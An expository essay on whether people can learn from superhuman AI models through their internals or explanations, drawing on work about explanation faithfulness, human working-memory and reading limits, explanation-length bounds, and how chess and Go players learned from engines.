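# Whether humans gain understanding from a superhuman model's internals or from its explanations

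## What it means to understand a superhuman model

A superhuman model is an artificial intelligence system that outperforms the best people at a given task. A chess program can be superhuman even if it can do nothing else. Such systems often reach correct conclusions for reasons that nobody can state. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game surprised both him and the commentators, and AlphaGo had no way to explain it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) call the move exceptionally strong and treat it as a prominent example of knowledge that a machine had and people lacked.

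People who want to know why a superhuman program chose a move can study how the program computes, or they can get an explanation of the move that a person can follow. Whether either approach gives them new understanding depends a good deal on what "understanding" means and on what they are trying to understand.

### Internals and explanations

The systems in question are neural networks. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, describes a neural network as a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters, arranged in layers. Suppose the task is to tell whether a small picture shows a cat. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels enters the network as a list of 784 numbers. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple nonlinear function, most commonly one that turns negative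 numbers into zero:

$$x_j = \sigma_j(W_j x_{j-1} + b_j)$$

Here $x_{j-1}$ is the input list, $W_j$ the table of weights, $b_j$ the constants and $\sigma_j$ the nonlinear function. The last layer outputs the answer, such as the probability that the picture shows a cat. A training procedure adjusts the parameters, example by example, until the answers are right, without anyone writing rules about whiskers into the network.

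A model's internals are its weights, its activations (the intermediate numbers its layers compute for a particular input), and any structure researchers find in them. Anyone who has the model file can inspect all of these numbers, change them, and rerun the model. But there may be billions of them, all unlabeled, so someone can have complete access to the internals and still have no idea why the model answered as it did.

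An explanation is an account of a conclusion, given to a person as words, examples, a program or a proof. Researchers compute some explanations from a model's internals, for example by highlighting the words in a text that most influenced the answer. Language models also write explanations of their own answers. An explanation can be convincing and still misdescribe the process that produced the answer. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how accurately an explanation describes that process.

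### What counts as understanding

Understanding something means grasping it well enough to say why it holds, handle new cases and use the knowledge without the AI. The philosophers Queloz and Beckmann (2026) illustrate this with a car engine in *Why We Care About Understanding*. A novice driver knows to pull over when the temperature gauge is in the red. A mechanic knows that the radiator cools a fluid, that the fluid circulates through the engine, and that a faulty thermostat can block it, so she can work out which repair will help in a case nobody has described to her. On their account, she has a mental model of the engine, an internal representation whose parts relate to one another as the engine's parts do.

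A person can have such a model without being able to put it into words. Queloz and Beckmann count a chess grandmaster's sense of a position as understanding, even when the grandmaster cannot explain it, because it carries over to new positions. So a person can have some of the abilities in the definition without the others, and may learn from a machine how to handle new cases well before being able to say why the method works.

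People can verify a conclusion, meaning establish that it is correct, without understanding it. For example, Lean is a programming language for writing proofs so that software can check every step. The software accepts a sound proof even if no living mathematician can follow it, which became a practical problem with the machine-written proofs of 2026.

Trusting a model for its track record requires even less, since it needs only a count of past successes. Queloz and Beckmann point out that two agents with the same record may differ in ways that show only on unfamiliar cases, like two students who both get full marks on an exam when one has memorised the answers. With a superhuman model, people often have little to go on besides an excellent record, which is a fair reason to take its advice in ordinary cases but a poor guide to how well it will do in unusual ones.

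Psychologists have found that the feeling of understanding can be unreliable. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil ran a series of experiments on what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later paper on the same effect, describes the procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper or a can opener. For four of these, they then wrote a step-by-step account of the mechanism, with each step causing the next. Next they tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

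People claimed to understand more before they tried to explain something than they did afterwards. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (capital cities), stories (film plots) or procedures (cooking pasta), a difference that general overconfidence would not produce. *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) likewise describes adults as much more accurate about those other kinds of knowledge.

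People rate their understanding of a device lower after trying to explain it, but the reason is less clear than it used to be. The standard interpretation was that writing out how a zipper works shows people the gaps in what they know about zippers. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, ran three preregistered studies and found that people who tried to explain a zipper also lowered their ratings for how snow forms, so some of the drop may be a general loss of confidence. Either way, a person's report that they understand a machine's move is weak evidence if they have not yet tried to explain it. Two other confusions seem likely with AI systems in particular. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes how people mistake knowing how to operate a device for knowing how its parts produce the result, and *Illusions of Understanding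 in the Sciences* raises the possibility that people count information they could easily get from a search engine or an AI as their own knowledge.

### The model and the subject it is good at

A person who studies a Go program might come to understand the program or the game. Someone could learn to predict the program's moves without seeing why they are good, and a professional could improve by copying its openings while knowing nothing about neural networks.

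Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, made the distinction precise for classification tasks, where the job is to put each case into a category. They write $f$ for the true rule that assigns each input its correct label and $g$ for the rule the model actually follows. The model's error on an input $X$ is then

$$z(X) = \mathbb{I}[f(X) \neq g(X)]$$

which is 1 where the two rules disagree and 0 elsewhere. A person has their own approximation of each of these, and researchers can measure understanding as the distance between the approximation and the real thing. In some tasks people already know $f$, because human judgement sets the correct answer, as when a model sorts articles by topic. Chen and colleagues call these emulation tasks. In discovery tasks, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, people do not fully know $f$. Anything at which a model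 is superhuman belongs with the discovery tasks.

Chen and colleagues' main result is a pair of theorems. If a person cannot see the model's prediction, an explanation derived from the model can improve their understanding of $g$. If they can see the prediction, an explanation derived from the model alone cannot improve their understanding of $f$, or of where the model errs, beyond what the prediction already gave them. This is because the explanation is computed from $g$, so once the input and the model are fixed, it adds no information about the true label. The proof also assumes that the prediction is already the model's best possible guess. A person with no knowledge of the subject can do no better than follow the prediction.

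One example is an alien who knows no human language and has to sort texts by topic. If the alien sees the word "basketball" highlighted, it learns that the model associates this string of symbols with the sports category, but not what sport is or when the model has made a mistake.

Whether an explanation helps depends on the knowledge a person brings to the task. A reader who sees that a model judged a defendant's risk of reoffending by race can use what they already know to conclude that the judgement is suspect. An explanation may also lead a person to new knowledge. In one set of hotel reviews, a model treated the word "Chicago" as a sign that a review was fake. The hotels were in Chicago, but people who invent a stay tend to name the city, while real guests tend to mention a street or neighbourhood. A person who works this out from the highlighted word and their own knowledge of how people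 write has learned something about lying.

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 242 people judged from age and education whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, while seeing a model's prediction and a highlighted feature. When the researchers replaced the feature names with "A" and "B", so that participants had little to reason with, agreement with the predictions rose from 54 to 71 percent. Among the 70 participants who held the expected views about income, agreement was 91 percent when the explanation fitted those views and 84 percent when it did not, although the predictions were the same. The experiment measures how readily people accept a model's predictions, and Chen and colleagues note that it does not directly test the theorems.

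The result applies to anything derived from the model alone, including both explanations and findings about its internals. But the comparison is with a person who can already see the model's prediction. Without the prediction, someone who has absorbed part of $g$ should still handle new cases better than before, provided $g$ was better than their own rule. Chen and colleagues extend the argument to lasting, general understanding and find that the person remains bounded by the model, though at Go that bound is far above human play. The more serious restriction is that a person without independent knowledge of the subject can't catch the model's errors, however much explanation they get. The proof also doesn't cover a network whose internals hold useful information that its output ignores.

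### What people know and what machines know

Schut and colleagues picture human and machine knowledge as two overlapping circles. $H$ holds human concepts and knowledge and the abilities they give rise to, and $M$ holds the machine's. Each circle has a part outside the other. The part of $M$ outside $H$, written $M - H$, is machine-only knowledge, which a model represents and uses but no person yet has. They think most research on the insides of networks has stayed in the overlap because researchers looked for concepts they could already name.

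A chess position from Schut and colleagues' paper suggests what the outer region might contain. White's queen and rooks are aimed at Black's weakened king, and most players would keep attacking by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, moves its queen to c1 and begins to regroup on the other side of the board. The plan is slow and takes pressure off Black's king, but AlphaZero calculates that only this plan keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues say the idea behind it is hard to name without oversimplifying.

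Not every superhuman result reflects knowledge of this kind. The paper lists raw computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not have as three possible sources. If a program wins only because it examines far more continuations than a person could, people may have little to learn from it. The other two sources are more promising, and the researchers tried to teach four grandmasters some of what AlphaZero had found. They chose grandmasters partly because players that strong might be able to grasp the new ideas with some help, which fits well with Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the learner has to bring knowledge of the subject.

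### Understanding as compression

A tradition in computer science offers a more exact account of what gets across when people understand. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin put it as "comprehension is compression". Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets over two decades, and Johannes Kepler replaced the records with three short laws from which anyone can recompute the positions, given a few starting values. Write $L(D)$ for the length of the data $D$ written out in full, $L(M)$ for the length of a model of the data, and $L(D \mid M)$ for what remains to be written down once one has the model. The model compresses the data if

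$$L(M) + L(D \mid M) < L(D)$$

Prediction and compression are closely related, because information that can be predicted doesn't need to be stored. Ilya Sutskever, a leading designer of language models, has argued along these lines that a network that predicts the next word of a text well enough must learn about the reality the text describes. For example, to predict the culprit's name at the end of a detective story, it has to follow the plot.

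Queloz and Beckmann think it is only partly true that understanding is compression. Kepler's laws compress Brahe's catalogue by using patterns in the motion of the planets. A stenographer could also shorten the catalogue by rewriting it in shorthand, but that would only use patterns in the notation, and the stenographer would understand the heavens no better. They call compression a "representational shadow" of understanding, because a good mental model makes compression possible, but we can't tell what someone has understood just from the fact that they have compressed something.

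The shortest form is also not always the one that people can use. Logicians can define "and", "or", "not" and the other connectives from a single one, written ↑, that means "not both". This vocabulary is very small, but "A or B" becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B), and ordinary reasoning becomes very tedious.

Queloz and Beckmann argue that human understanding consists of a few clear principles largely for social reasons, because people have to show others that they know what they are doing and have to teach. A network trained only to predict doesn't have to do either, so we should expect it to have what they call opaque understanding, meaning that it predicts accurately using a model too complex to communicate. This is a philosophical argument in a draft paper, without experimental support, but it gives a reason why superhuman models might be hard to learn from even when they have captured something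 real. In terms of the formula, people need an $M$ short enough to hold in mind that still leaves $L(D \mid M)$ small, and such an $M$ may not exist for every subject. Freeborn's hypothesis is even more discouraging. He suspects that a network's competence is usually scattered over many fragments, each reliable in its own region, so there may be nothing like Kepler's laws to find inside it.

### How researchers test for it

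The feeling of understanding is a poor guide, so researchers need to test what people can do. One common test shows a person new inputs and asks them to predict the model's answers. The score measures simulatability, which concerns the person's grasp of $g$. Chen and colleagues' alien could do well on this test.

A direct test of understanding has people solve new problems alone, before and after learning from the model. Many published experiments use an easier test that leaves the model's prediction on the screen and scores the joint decision. People can improve that score simply by agreeing with a model that is usually right. Even when people work alone, their scores may rise because they have had practice, so a convincing study also needs a group that practised without the model's help.

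Explaining to others is the most demanding test of understanding and the hardest for researchers to score. Fluent people can sound as though they understand when they don't, while an expert whose skill is tacit may do badly. Queloz and Beckmann say that an explanation succeeds if it leaves the listener with a model they can use. Researchers should therefore have the person teach someone else and then test the learner on new problems, so that fluency alone doesn't earn a good score.

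## How much a person can read and hold in mind

Kepler's three laws are short enough for a student to keep in mind while using them on a problem. A superhuman model's knowledge may not come in such small pieces, so people's understanding of it depends a good deal on how much they can read, remember and think about at once. Psychologists have measured these capacities since the 1950s and found them to be small.

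### What fits in working memory

In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), the psychologist George Miller compared two human limits that both seemed to be near seven. The first came from experiments in which people heard a tone and had to say which one it was from a known set. They almost never made mistakes with two or three tones, but made many once the set grew beyond about six. Psychologists measured this performance in bits, where one bit is what a person learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception* gives an average of around 2.5 bits across many such studies, enough to tell apart five or six alternatives.

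The other limit concerned working memory, the few items a person can keep in mind and operate on at once. People who hear a list and repeat it back manage about seven items, and Miller noticed that this number depends surprisingly little on how much information each item carries. People could repeat about nine binary digits, at one bit each, and about five words drawn from a list of a thousand, at roughly ten bits each. Working memory seems to hold a small number of what Miller called chunks, and how much fits in a chunk depends on what the person already knows.

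Nelson Cowan argued in *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001) that seven is too high an estimate of how many items people can hold in mind. Someone who hears seven digits can repeat them silently or group them, as people do with telephone numbers, and so remember more. Cowan reviewed experiments that blocked these strategies. In one design, people see several coloured squares for a fraction of a second, then see them again after a short gap, when one colour may have changed. Most do well with three or four squares and get steadily worse with more. Cowan estimated that adults can hold three to five chunks, or about four.

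People also have to work out how the things they hold in mind relate to one another. In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) tested this by giving bar charts to 30 academics and graduate students who were used to reading such data. An easy problem might concern how much people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and how that preference changes with the flavour. A harder one might add that this change depends on whether the cake is iced. The researchers designed the problems so that nobody could solve them by taking the variables a few at a time. Accuracy and speed dropped from three variables to four, and with five variables people did no better than chance. The charts were in front of them, so forgetting the data can't have been the main difficulty.

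An explanation can mention far more than four things if the reader can deal with them in small groups. It becomes hard to follow when a single step depends on five things together. That may be part of why AlphaZero's queen move is so hard to put into words, although Schut and colleagues didn't test this.

### How fast people take in information

Marc Brysbaert (2019) pooled 190 studies in *How Many Words Do We Read per Minute?* and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. A page of unfamiliar mathematics takes much longer to read than a page of ordinary prose.

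Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put reading, typing and many other activities on one scale. They asked how many bits a second a person gets through, counting only differences that matter to the task. An advanced typist copying a manuscript types 120 words a minute. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit for someone who has seen the text before it, which gives

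$$I = 2\ \tfrac{\text{words}}{\text{s}} \cdot 5\ \tfrac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}} \cdot 1\ \tfrac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}} = 10\ \tfrac{\text{bits}}{\text{s}}$$

Meister put it another way to The Transmitter: the typist could produce about a thousand different strings of letters in the next second.

People also take in information slowly before they move their hands, so slow fingers don't explain the result. In one record attempt at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded, the solver first studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about $2^{65}$ arrangements, so the solver took in about 12 bits a second. The record holder for memorising binary digits recalled 1,467 of them after five minutes of study, or about 5 bits a second, and the record for memorising a shuffled pack of cards is about 18 bits a second. Zheng and Meister's table gives higher rates for reading, speech and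 recognising objects, between 28 and 50 bits a second. All of these rates are tiny compared with the billion or so bits a second that they estimate the senses gather.

The exact figures depend on the method. The table's figure of 39 bits a second for speech comes from a comparison of 17 languages. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) used a language model to estimate how surprising each word of real conversations was, given the words before it, and got 13 bits a second. A listener who has followed the conversation can guess much of what comes next, so they get less information from each word. The same is presumably true of an expert reading in their own field.

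Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, whose comment is summarised in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), object that the limit leaves out the unconscious control of movement, which they think engages most neurons in the central nervous system. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024), though, that he found the argument for the limit convincing for conscious tasks. Some learning is also unconscious, but Zheng and Meister reply that it may amount to very few bits. They give the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes. If a kitten sees stripes only within a 40-degree range instead of at all angles, a brain that adapts perfectly has learned $\log_2(180/40)$, or about 2 bits. This reply seems weak for skills, since a chess player's feel for a position must contain much more information than the statistics of stripes.

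A more basic worry is that bits may be the wrong measure. *Information Theory and Cognition* points out that information theory deals with whole sets of possible messages, while someone studying thought usually cares about a particular message. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes the rate that Zheng and Meister estimate as the uncertainty about an outcome that a person can remove each second. A chess player who thinks for 20 minutes and then picks one of 30 legal moves has produced about 5 bits, or one every four minutes, but that doesn't mean she did little thinking. The rate is a reasonable guide to how fast someone can absorb an explanation, but it leaves out most of what they do with it afterwards.

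### Reading a model from beginning to end

Anyone who downloads an open model already has a perfect account of it in one sense, because the code and the weights determine everything it does. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, estimate in an appendix how much of such an account a person could read. At 238 words a minute, 4.6 characters a word and 7 bits a character, someone who never stopped to sleep would get through

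$$238 \times 4.6 \times 7 \times 525{,}600 \approx 4 \times 10^9\ \text{bits a year}$$

where 525,600 is the number of minutes in a year. A model with 7 billion parameters, which is very small by the standards of 2026, holds 56 billion bits if each parameter takes up 8 bits. Reading it would take 14 years, or 42 at eight hours a day.

In print, the same number of characters would fill about 19,000 books of 90,000 words each. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) estimates that a person who reads two books a week for 70 years reads 7,280. The most extreme reader it mentions is the British prime minister William Gladstone, who claimed to have read 22,000.

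Fourteen years is also too optimistic. It is based on seven bits per character, which is the space a character takes up in a computer, but English gives a reader only about one bit of new information per character. Weights look close to random, so a reader can't guess the next one from the last. At Zheng and Meister's 10 bits a second, taking in all the small model's weights would last nearly 180 years. Remembering them would be harder still. Suzuki and Wang cite the record for reciting the digits of pi, 70,000 digits or about 233,000 bits, and the small model holds about 240,000 times as much. The obstacle is probably how slowly the brain takes in information, not how much it can store. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* describes an upper bound of about $10^{14}$ synapses at around 5 bits each, which would be enough for thousands of such models.

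Even someone who finished reading the weights and remembered every number wouldn't understand the model. Whether one weight matters depends on a great many others, so to learn why the model gave a certain answer, the reader would have to find the few facts that mattered among billions while holding only about four things in mind at a time. They could calculate an answer by hand, but a typical language model performs about one multiplication per weight for each word or piece of a word it writes. At one multiplication a second, each word or piece would take about 220 years.

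In a similar case, the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle thought the man still wouldn't understand Chinese if he learned the book by heart. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, disagrees with Searle about the room but holds that the intelligence is in the rulebook, which has to contain general rules because no finite list of answers could cover every question. Even on that view, the man can't say why an answer is right, and neither could someone who had memorised a model's weights.

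### Chunks, paper and other people

Working memory may hold only four chunks, but a chunk can be large. Miller described how a colleague, Sidney Smith, taught himself to convert groups of binary digits into single units until he could repeat back 40 digits.

The classic study of chunking in experts is *Perception in Chess* (1973), by William Chase and Herbert Simon. They showed a chess position for five seconds to a master, a strong amateur and a beginner and asked each to rebuild it from memory. With positions from the middle of real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When they arranged the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared. The master evidently had an ordinary memory but saw a real position as a handful of familiar groups, such as a castled king behind its pawns, while the beginner saw two dozen separate pieces. Three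 players are a very small sample, but the large difference between real and random positions has held up in later studies with more players. Those studies also found that masters keep a slight edge even on random boards, perhaps because a few familiar groups turn up by chance.

Chunks take a long time to acquire. Simon and Chase guessed, in *Skill in Chess* (1973), that a master has spent between 10,000 and 50,000 hours looking at chess positions. Estimates put the number of patterns a master knows in the tens of thousands. Even if there are 50,000 and each contains a generous 100 bits, someone who learned them in 10,000 hours took in about one bit of lasting knowledge every seven seconds, far below the rate at which people read. A master can't hand the chunks over to a student, who has to put in most of the same hours. And chunks learned from human games may be of little help in understanding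 a machine's idea that seldom appears in those games.

Using paper or other external memory takes much less effort. Few people can multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, but most can do it on paper, because each step involves only a couple of digits and a carry, and the rest stays on the page. However, the reader has to know where to look and can take in what is on the page only as fast as they can read it. Paper also does little for someone who needs to relate five variables at once, as the people looking at Halford's charts found. A good notation can help by letting one symbol stand for a group of variables, but the reader then has to learn that symbol as a chunk.

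People can also divide the work. Five thousand readers could get through the 7-billion-parameter model in about a day. A group can think about many things in parallel, which one person apparently can't, for reasons Meister described to Scientific American as "a deep mystery". But its members have to tell each other what they have found, at about the 13 bits a second of conversation, and a thousand specialists form almost half a million pairs. Division of labour works best when a subject can be divided into parts that affect each other in a few simple ways. The person who designs a car's radiator, for example, needs to know only a little about the thermostat. Nobody knows in advance how to divide a neural network into parts like these.

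When dividing the work among specialists does succeed, each one understands one part and takes the others on trust. The group may be able to explain a result and extend it to new cases even though no single member can do either. This would not count as understanding if one person must understand the whole, but a lot of modern science would also fail that standard. A less strict standard would count it.

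### How short a complete explanation can be

Grouping information into chunks, writing it down and working with colleagues all help people cope with a long explanation. Suzuki and Wang asked whether a complete explanation of a good model could be short. They treat shortness as a requirement for any usable explanation, and teaching experiments have also found a limit on useful length.

They define an explanation as completely faithful if a fixed program can compute from it the probability that the model gives to every possible output, as precisely as anyone likes. For a model $A$ that receives an input $x$, and for any output $y$, they prove that

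$$-\log Q_A(y \mid x) + L_\Lambda |e_x| + 2\log\left(L_\Lambda |e_x| + 1\right) \;\geq\; C_U(y \mid x) + c$$

Here $Q_A(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$. If $y$ is the correct output, $-\log Q_A(y \mid x)$ measures the model's prediction error, which is zero when the model is certain of $y$ and grows as it gives $y$ less probability. Suzuki and Wang call this quantity the logarithmic perplexity. The explanation of what the model does on $x$ is $e_x$, its length in characters is $|e_x|$, and $L_\Lambda$ is the largest number of bits that any character needs (7 for plain English text). The term $C_U(y \mid x)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $y$ given $x$, the length of the shortest program that outputs $y$ from $x$. The second logarithm is small compared with the explanation's length, and the constant $c$ is the same for every model and task.

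The general result comes from averaging over the inputs and correct outputs in the model's environment. Up to small terms, the model's prediction error plus the length of a completely faithful explanation is at least the complexity of the environment.

The proof turns the explanation into a program that prints $y$. The explanation contains enough information to recover the model's probabilities. We divide the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each possible output, with widths equal to the outputs' probabilities. A binary fraction inside the segment for $y$ identifies $y$, and it needs only about $-\log Q_A(y \mid x)$ digits, because wider segments contain shorter fractions. The explanation, this fraction and a fixed decoder together form a program that prints $y$, so their total length can't be less than that of the shortest such program. The second logarithm accounts for the extra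 length needed to mark where the explanation ends. This is the same sum as $L(M) + L(D \mid M)$ for Kepler's laws, with the explanation as $M$ and the prediction error as the part $M$ leaves to be written down.

Suppose a model is asked to write out, as a single answer, a table of zeros and ones with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Each cell contains 1 if its row and column numbers add up to an even number, and 0 otherwise. A one-line program can print this table, so $C_U(y \mid x)$ is tiny, and a perfect model can have a one-sentence explanation.

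If the table is filled by tossing a coin a million times, almost certainly no program much shorter than a million bits can print it. A model that reproduces the table perfectly has no prediction error, so a completely faithful explanation of the model must be about a million bits long, or 143,000 characters with no pattern. A model that guesses every cell has a very short explanation, but it gives the correct table a probability of $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, which makes its error a million bits. A model that has memorised half the table and guesses the rest has half a million bits of error and needs half a million bits of explanation.

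The coin tosses have to stay fixed for this to work. If someone tossed the coins again before every test, no model could do better than guess, and the prediction error alone would account for all the complexity. The theorem constrains the explanation only when a subject is predictable but has no short rule. It also rules out a long explanation that people can follow because it is repetitive. Suzuki and Wang point out that anyone could replace such an explanation with a short one that describes the repetition, and the theorem rules out the short one.

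Nobody can calculate whether a real subject is more like the first table or the second. Suzuki and Wang suspect that language is complex in their sense, because programs wrote poor text until very large models came along. But there could still be a short program that nobody has found.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that people should give up on complete faithfulness and explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the purpose at hand. The theorem sets no minimum length for such explanations, and Suzuki and Wang leave measuring partial faithfulness to future work. An explanation that covers most cases could still be very short. Kepler's laws, for example, are partial because they ignore the small pulls that planets exert on one another, but they are still useful.

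The theorem's inequality also requires very little of an explanation of a single conclusion. A Go program's next move is one of at most 362 possibilities, counting a pass, so about 9 bits are enough to name it. But a list of the probabilities that the program gives to each move would count as a completely faithful explanation of its choice, even though the list gives no reasons. So the theorem doesn't settle whether a short and honest reason for a move exists.

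Suzuki and Wang also note that their measure of complexity ignores how long a program takes to run. A short program could play perfect Go by checking every possible continuation, given vastly more time than the universe has existed. People with more memory and faster reading would learn no more from that program, which is one reason to doubt that memory and reading speed are the only limits on human understanding. AlphaZero learned only from its own games, so running its training code again with the same random numbers would in principle rebuild it exactly. By Suzuki and Wang's definition, that code would be a completely faithful explanation of AlphaZero. A programmer could read it in far less than 14 years but would still not know why the queen went to c1.

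## What chess and Go players learned from moves without reasons

A chess endgame database lists every possible position with a few given pieces on the board, together with the outcome under best play. It plays perfectly without a neural network, and the program that builds it is easier to read than AlphaZero's training code. Anyone can look up any position, but the database contains no reasons for the outcomes. Chess players have had such databases since the 1970s and Go players have had superhuman engines since 2017, so both groups have had years to learn what they can from answers alone.

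### Working backwards from checkmate

Suppose White has a king and queen against Black's lone king. The program lists every position with these pieces and marks those in which Black is already checkmated. It then marks every position from which White can reach one of these in a single move. Next it marks the positions in which every legal move by Black leads to a marked position. It repeats the last two steps until it can mark no more positions, and all the remaining positions are draws.

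Write $d(p)$ for the number of single moves, counting both sides, from a won position $p$ to checkmate. Then

$$d(p) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if Black is checkmated} \\ 1 + \min_q d(q) & \text{if White is to move} \\ 1 + \max_q d(q) & \text{if Black is to move} \end{cases}$$

where $q$ runs over the positions that one move can reach, and a draw counts as infinitely far from mate. White picks the quickest route and Black the slowest. In one simple case, White moves the king to c6, Black's king can only go to b8 or d8, and the queen mates at once either way, so the starting position has $d = 3$.

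A chess endgame database for king and queen against king has about 37,000 positions if the program treats mirror images as the same. Each extra piece multiplies the number by roughly 60. The seven-piece database, finished in 2018, covers about 424 trillion positions in 18.4 terabytes. A person would need about 37,000 years to read it at the speed that would get them through a small language model in 14 years.

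A player can look up a single position in an endgame database, but the entry contains only a verdict and a number. Some databases count the moves to checkmate, while others count the moves to the next winning capture or mate. In one position, White can take a rook and give mate on the third move, or ignore the rook and give mate on the second. The first kind of database recommends the faster mate and the second kind recommends taking the rook, but neither entry contains any reason for the move beyond the count.

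The longest forced wins with seven pieces take more than 500 moves. In one, the winning side plays over 510 moves before it captures a piece or moves a pawn. Tournament players can claim a draw after 50 such moves, so the defender could claim one long before losing. Chess authorities at first made exceptions for some endings, then dropped the exceptions as databases revealed longer and longer wins. Players can learn from the databases that a position thought to be drawn is won, but they can't learn to win it by memorising the line, because the defender can leave the line at any point.

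People do better with shorter endings. In 1977 the computer scientist Ken Thompson used his database of the queen against rook ending to play the rook's side against the American grandmaster Walter Browne. The side with the queen can always win the rook or give mate within 31 moves, but Browne failed to do it in 50. He studied the ending, tried again from another position, and took the rook on his fiftieth move.

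### An expert studies two bishops against a knight

In 1983 Thompson's database for two bishops against a knight overturned accepted theory by showing that the bishops generally win, although sometimes not within 50 moves. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, argued that a good learning program should be able to teach people what it finds. He wanted to know whether a person could master this ending, and he worked with John Roycroft, an endgame specialist whom IBM lent to his research group from April 1984 to October 1985. The group had Thompson's complete database, and Roycroft studied the ending and later took a test on it.

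Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, call Roycroft the world's foremost endgame scholar. They report that he achieved at least partial mastery of the ending but was unable to master all of it. Roycroft wrote about the work in his own paper, "Expert Against Oracle". Because he was the only learner, the test can't separate what he learned from the database from what he worked out from long experience. Still, he fell short of full mastery even though the ending has only five pieces and he could look up the best move in any position.

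Michie's group then turned to two bishops against a queen, which they expected to be harder still. They took a win of the greatest possible length from the database, sent it to 13 grandmasters, and asked them to divide it into phases of play. This is a good test of understanding because naming the phases requires at least a rough idea of what the moves are for. Only three replied, and all three asked the researchers not to make their comments public. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the problem's complexity had awed the grandmasters, though some of the ten who didn't reply may simply have been busy.

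John Nunn, an English grandmaster with a doctorate in mathematics, had more success making such databases useful to people. For *Secrets of Rook Endings* (1992) and two later books, he searched the databases for instructive positions and gave readers general rules along with the exceptions. The first book deals mainly with rook and pawn against rook, a common ending in real games that players already knew a good deal about. Nunn could use the database to check whether a rule failed in some position, but he had to think of the rule himself. Readers of these books are therefore learning from a grandmaster's explanation of the database, which Roycroft did not have.

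### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Go has far too many positions for a complete database, so players learn from engines that are much stronger than they are but not perfect. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, studied about 5.86 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. For each position they had KataGo, a superhuman open-source engine, choose its own move. They then compared the chance of winning that KataGo estimated after each move:

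$$\text{quality} = 100 - (W_{\text{engine}} - W_{\text{human}})$$

Both $W$ terms are percentages, so a move as good as the engine's scores 100. Move quality changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, then rose sharply.

They also recorded the move at which each game first departed from every earlier game in the collection. After superhuman engines arrived, this move began to come earlier, although it should come later as the collection grows. New moves had been 0.61 percentage points worse than ordinary ones. They then improved by 1.11 points while ordinary moves improved by about 0.60, so the gap nearly closed. Shin and colleagues leave open whether trying new moves caused the improvement or only accompanied it.

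In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) used the Go engine Leela Zero to evaluate the first 30 moves of 24,973 games from 2015 to 2019. Before strong engines were public, an average move by one of the 1,241 professionals lowered the chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the engine's choice. Afterwards this loss was 0.756 points smaller, or about 30 percent. The number of errors, defined as moves that lowered the chance of winning by at least 10 points, fell by 33.7 percent. Players couldn't consult an engine during these games, so they must have learned the better moves beforehand.

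Both studies use an engine to grade people who learned from engines. A player who had only learned to imitate an engine's choices would get a higher grade, even if some of those choices were mistaken. Game results offer a partial check. Choi and colleagues found that players under 27 improved more than older ones, and that the younger players' winning rate against the older ones rose from 53.1 to 58.5 percent. An engine's grades therefore seem to track real strength, although the younger players' winning rate might have risen somewhat even without engines.

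### What changed when players could question an engine

For more than a year after the match with Lee Sedol, professionals had AlphaGo's games but not the program. DeepMind, which built it, published 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself, and players argued about what the moves were for. Leela Zero came out in October 2017, and analysis tools soon followed. These let a player set up any position and see several good moves, the estimated chance of winning after each, and how play would probably continue. Players could also try their own move and see how much it lowered their estimated chance of winning.

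In *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2020) compared the two ways of learning using 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals. The gap between human and engine moves hardly changed between AlphaGo's match and the release of Leela Zero, then dropped markedly.

South Korean men have to serve 18 to 24 months in the military, where Go players had little time or computing power for Go engines. The researchers used players in service as a comparison group, which showed no significant improvement. When only AlphaGo's games were available, the other players gained 0.08 points more per move than those in service, which could easily be chance. Once open-source engines were out, the difference was 0.28 points, which is unlikely to be chance. Military service before AlphaGo had no clear effect on move quality, so missing practice doesn't seem to explain the difference.

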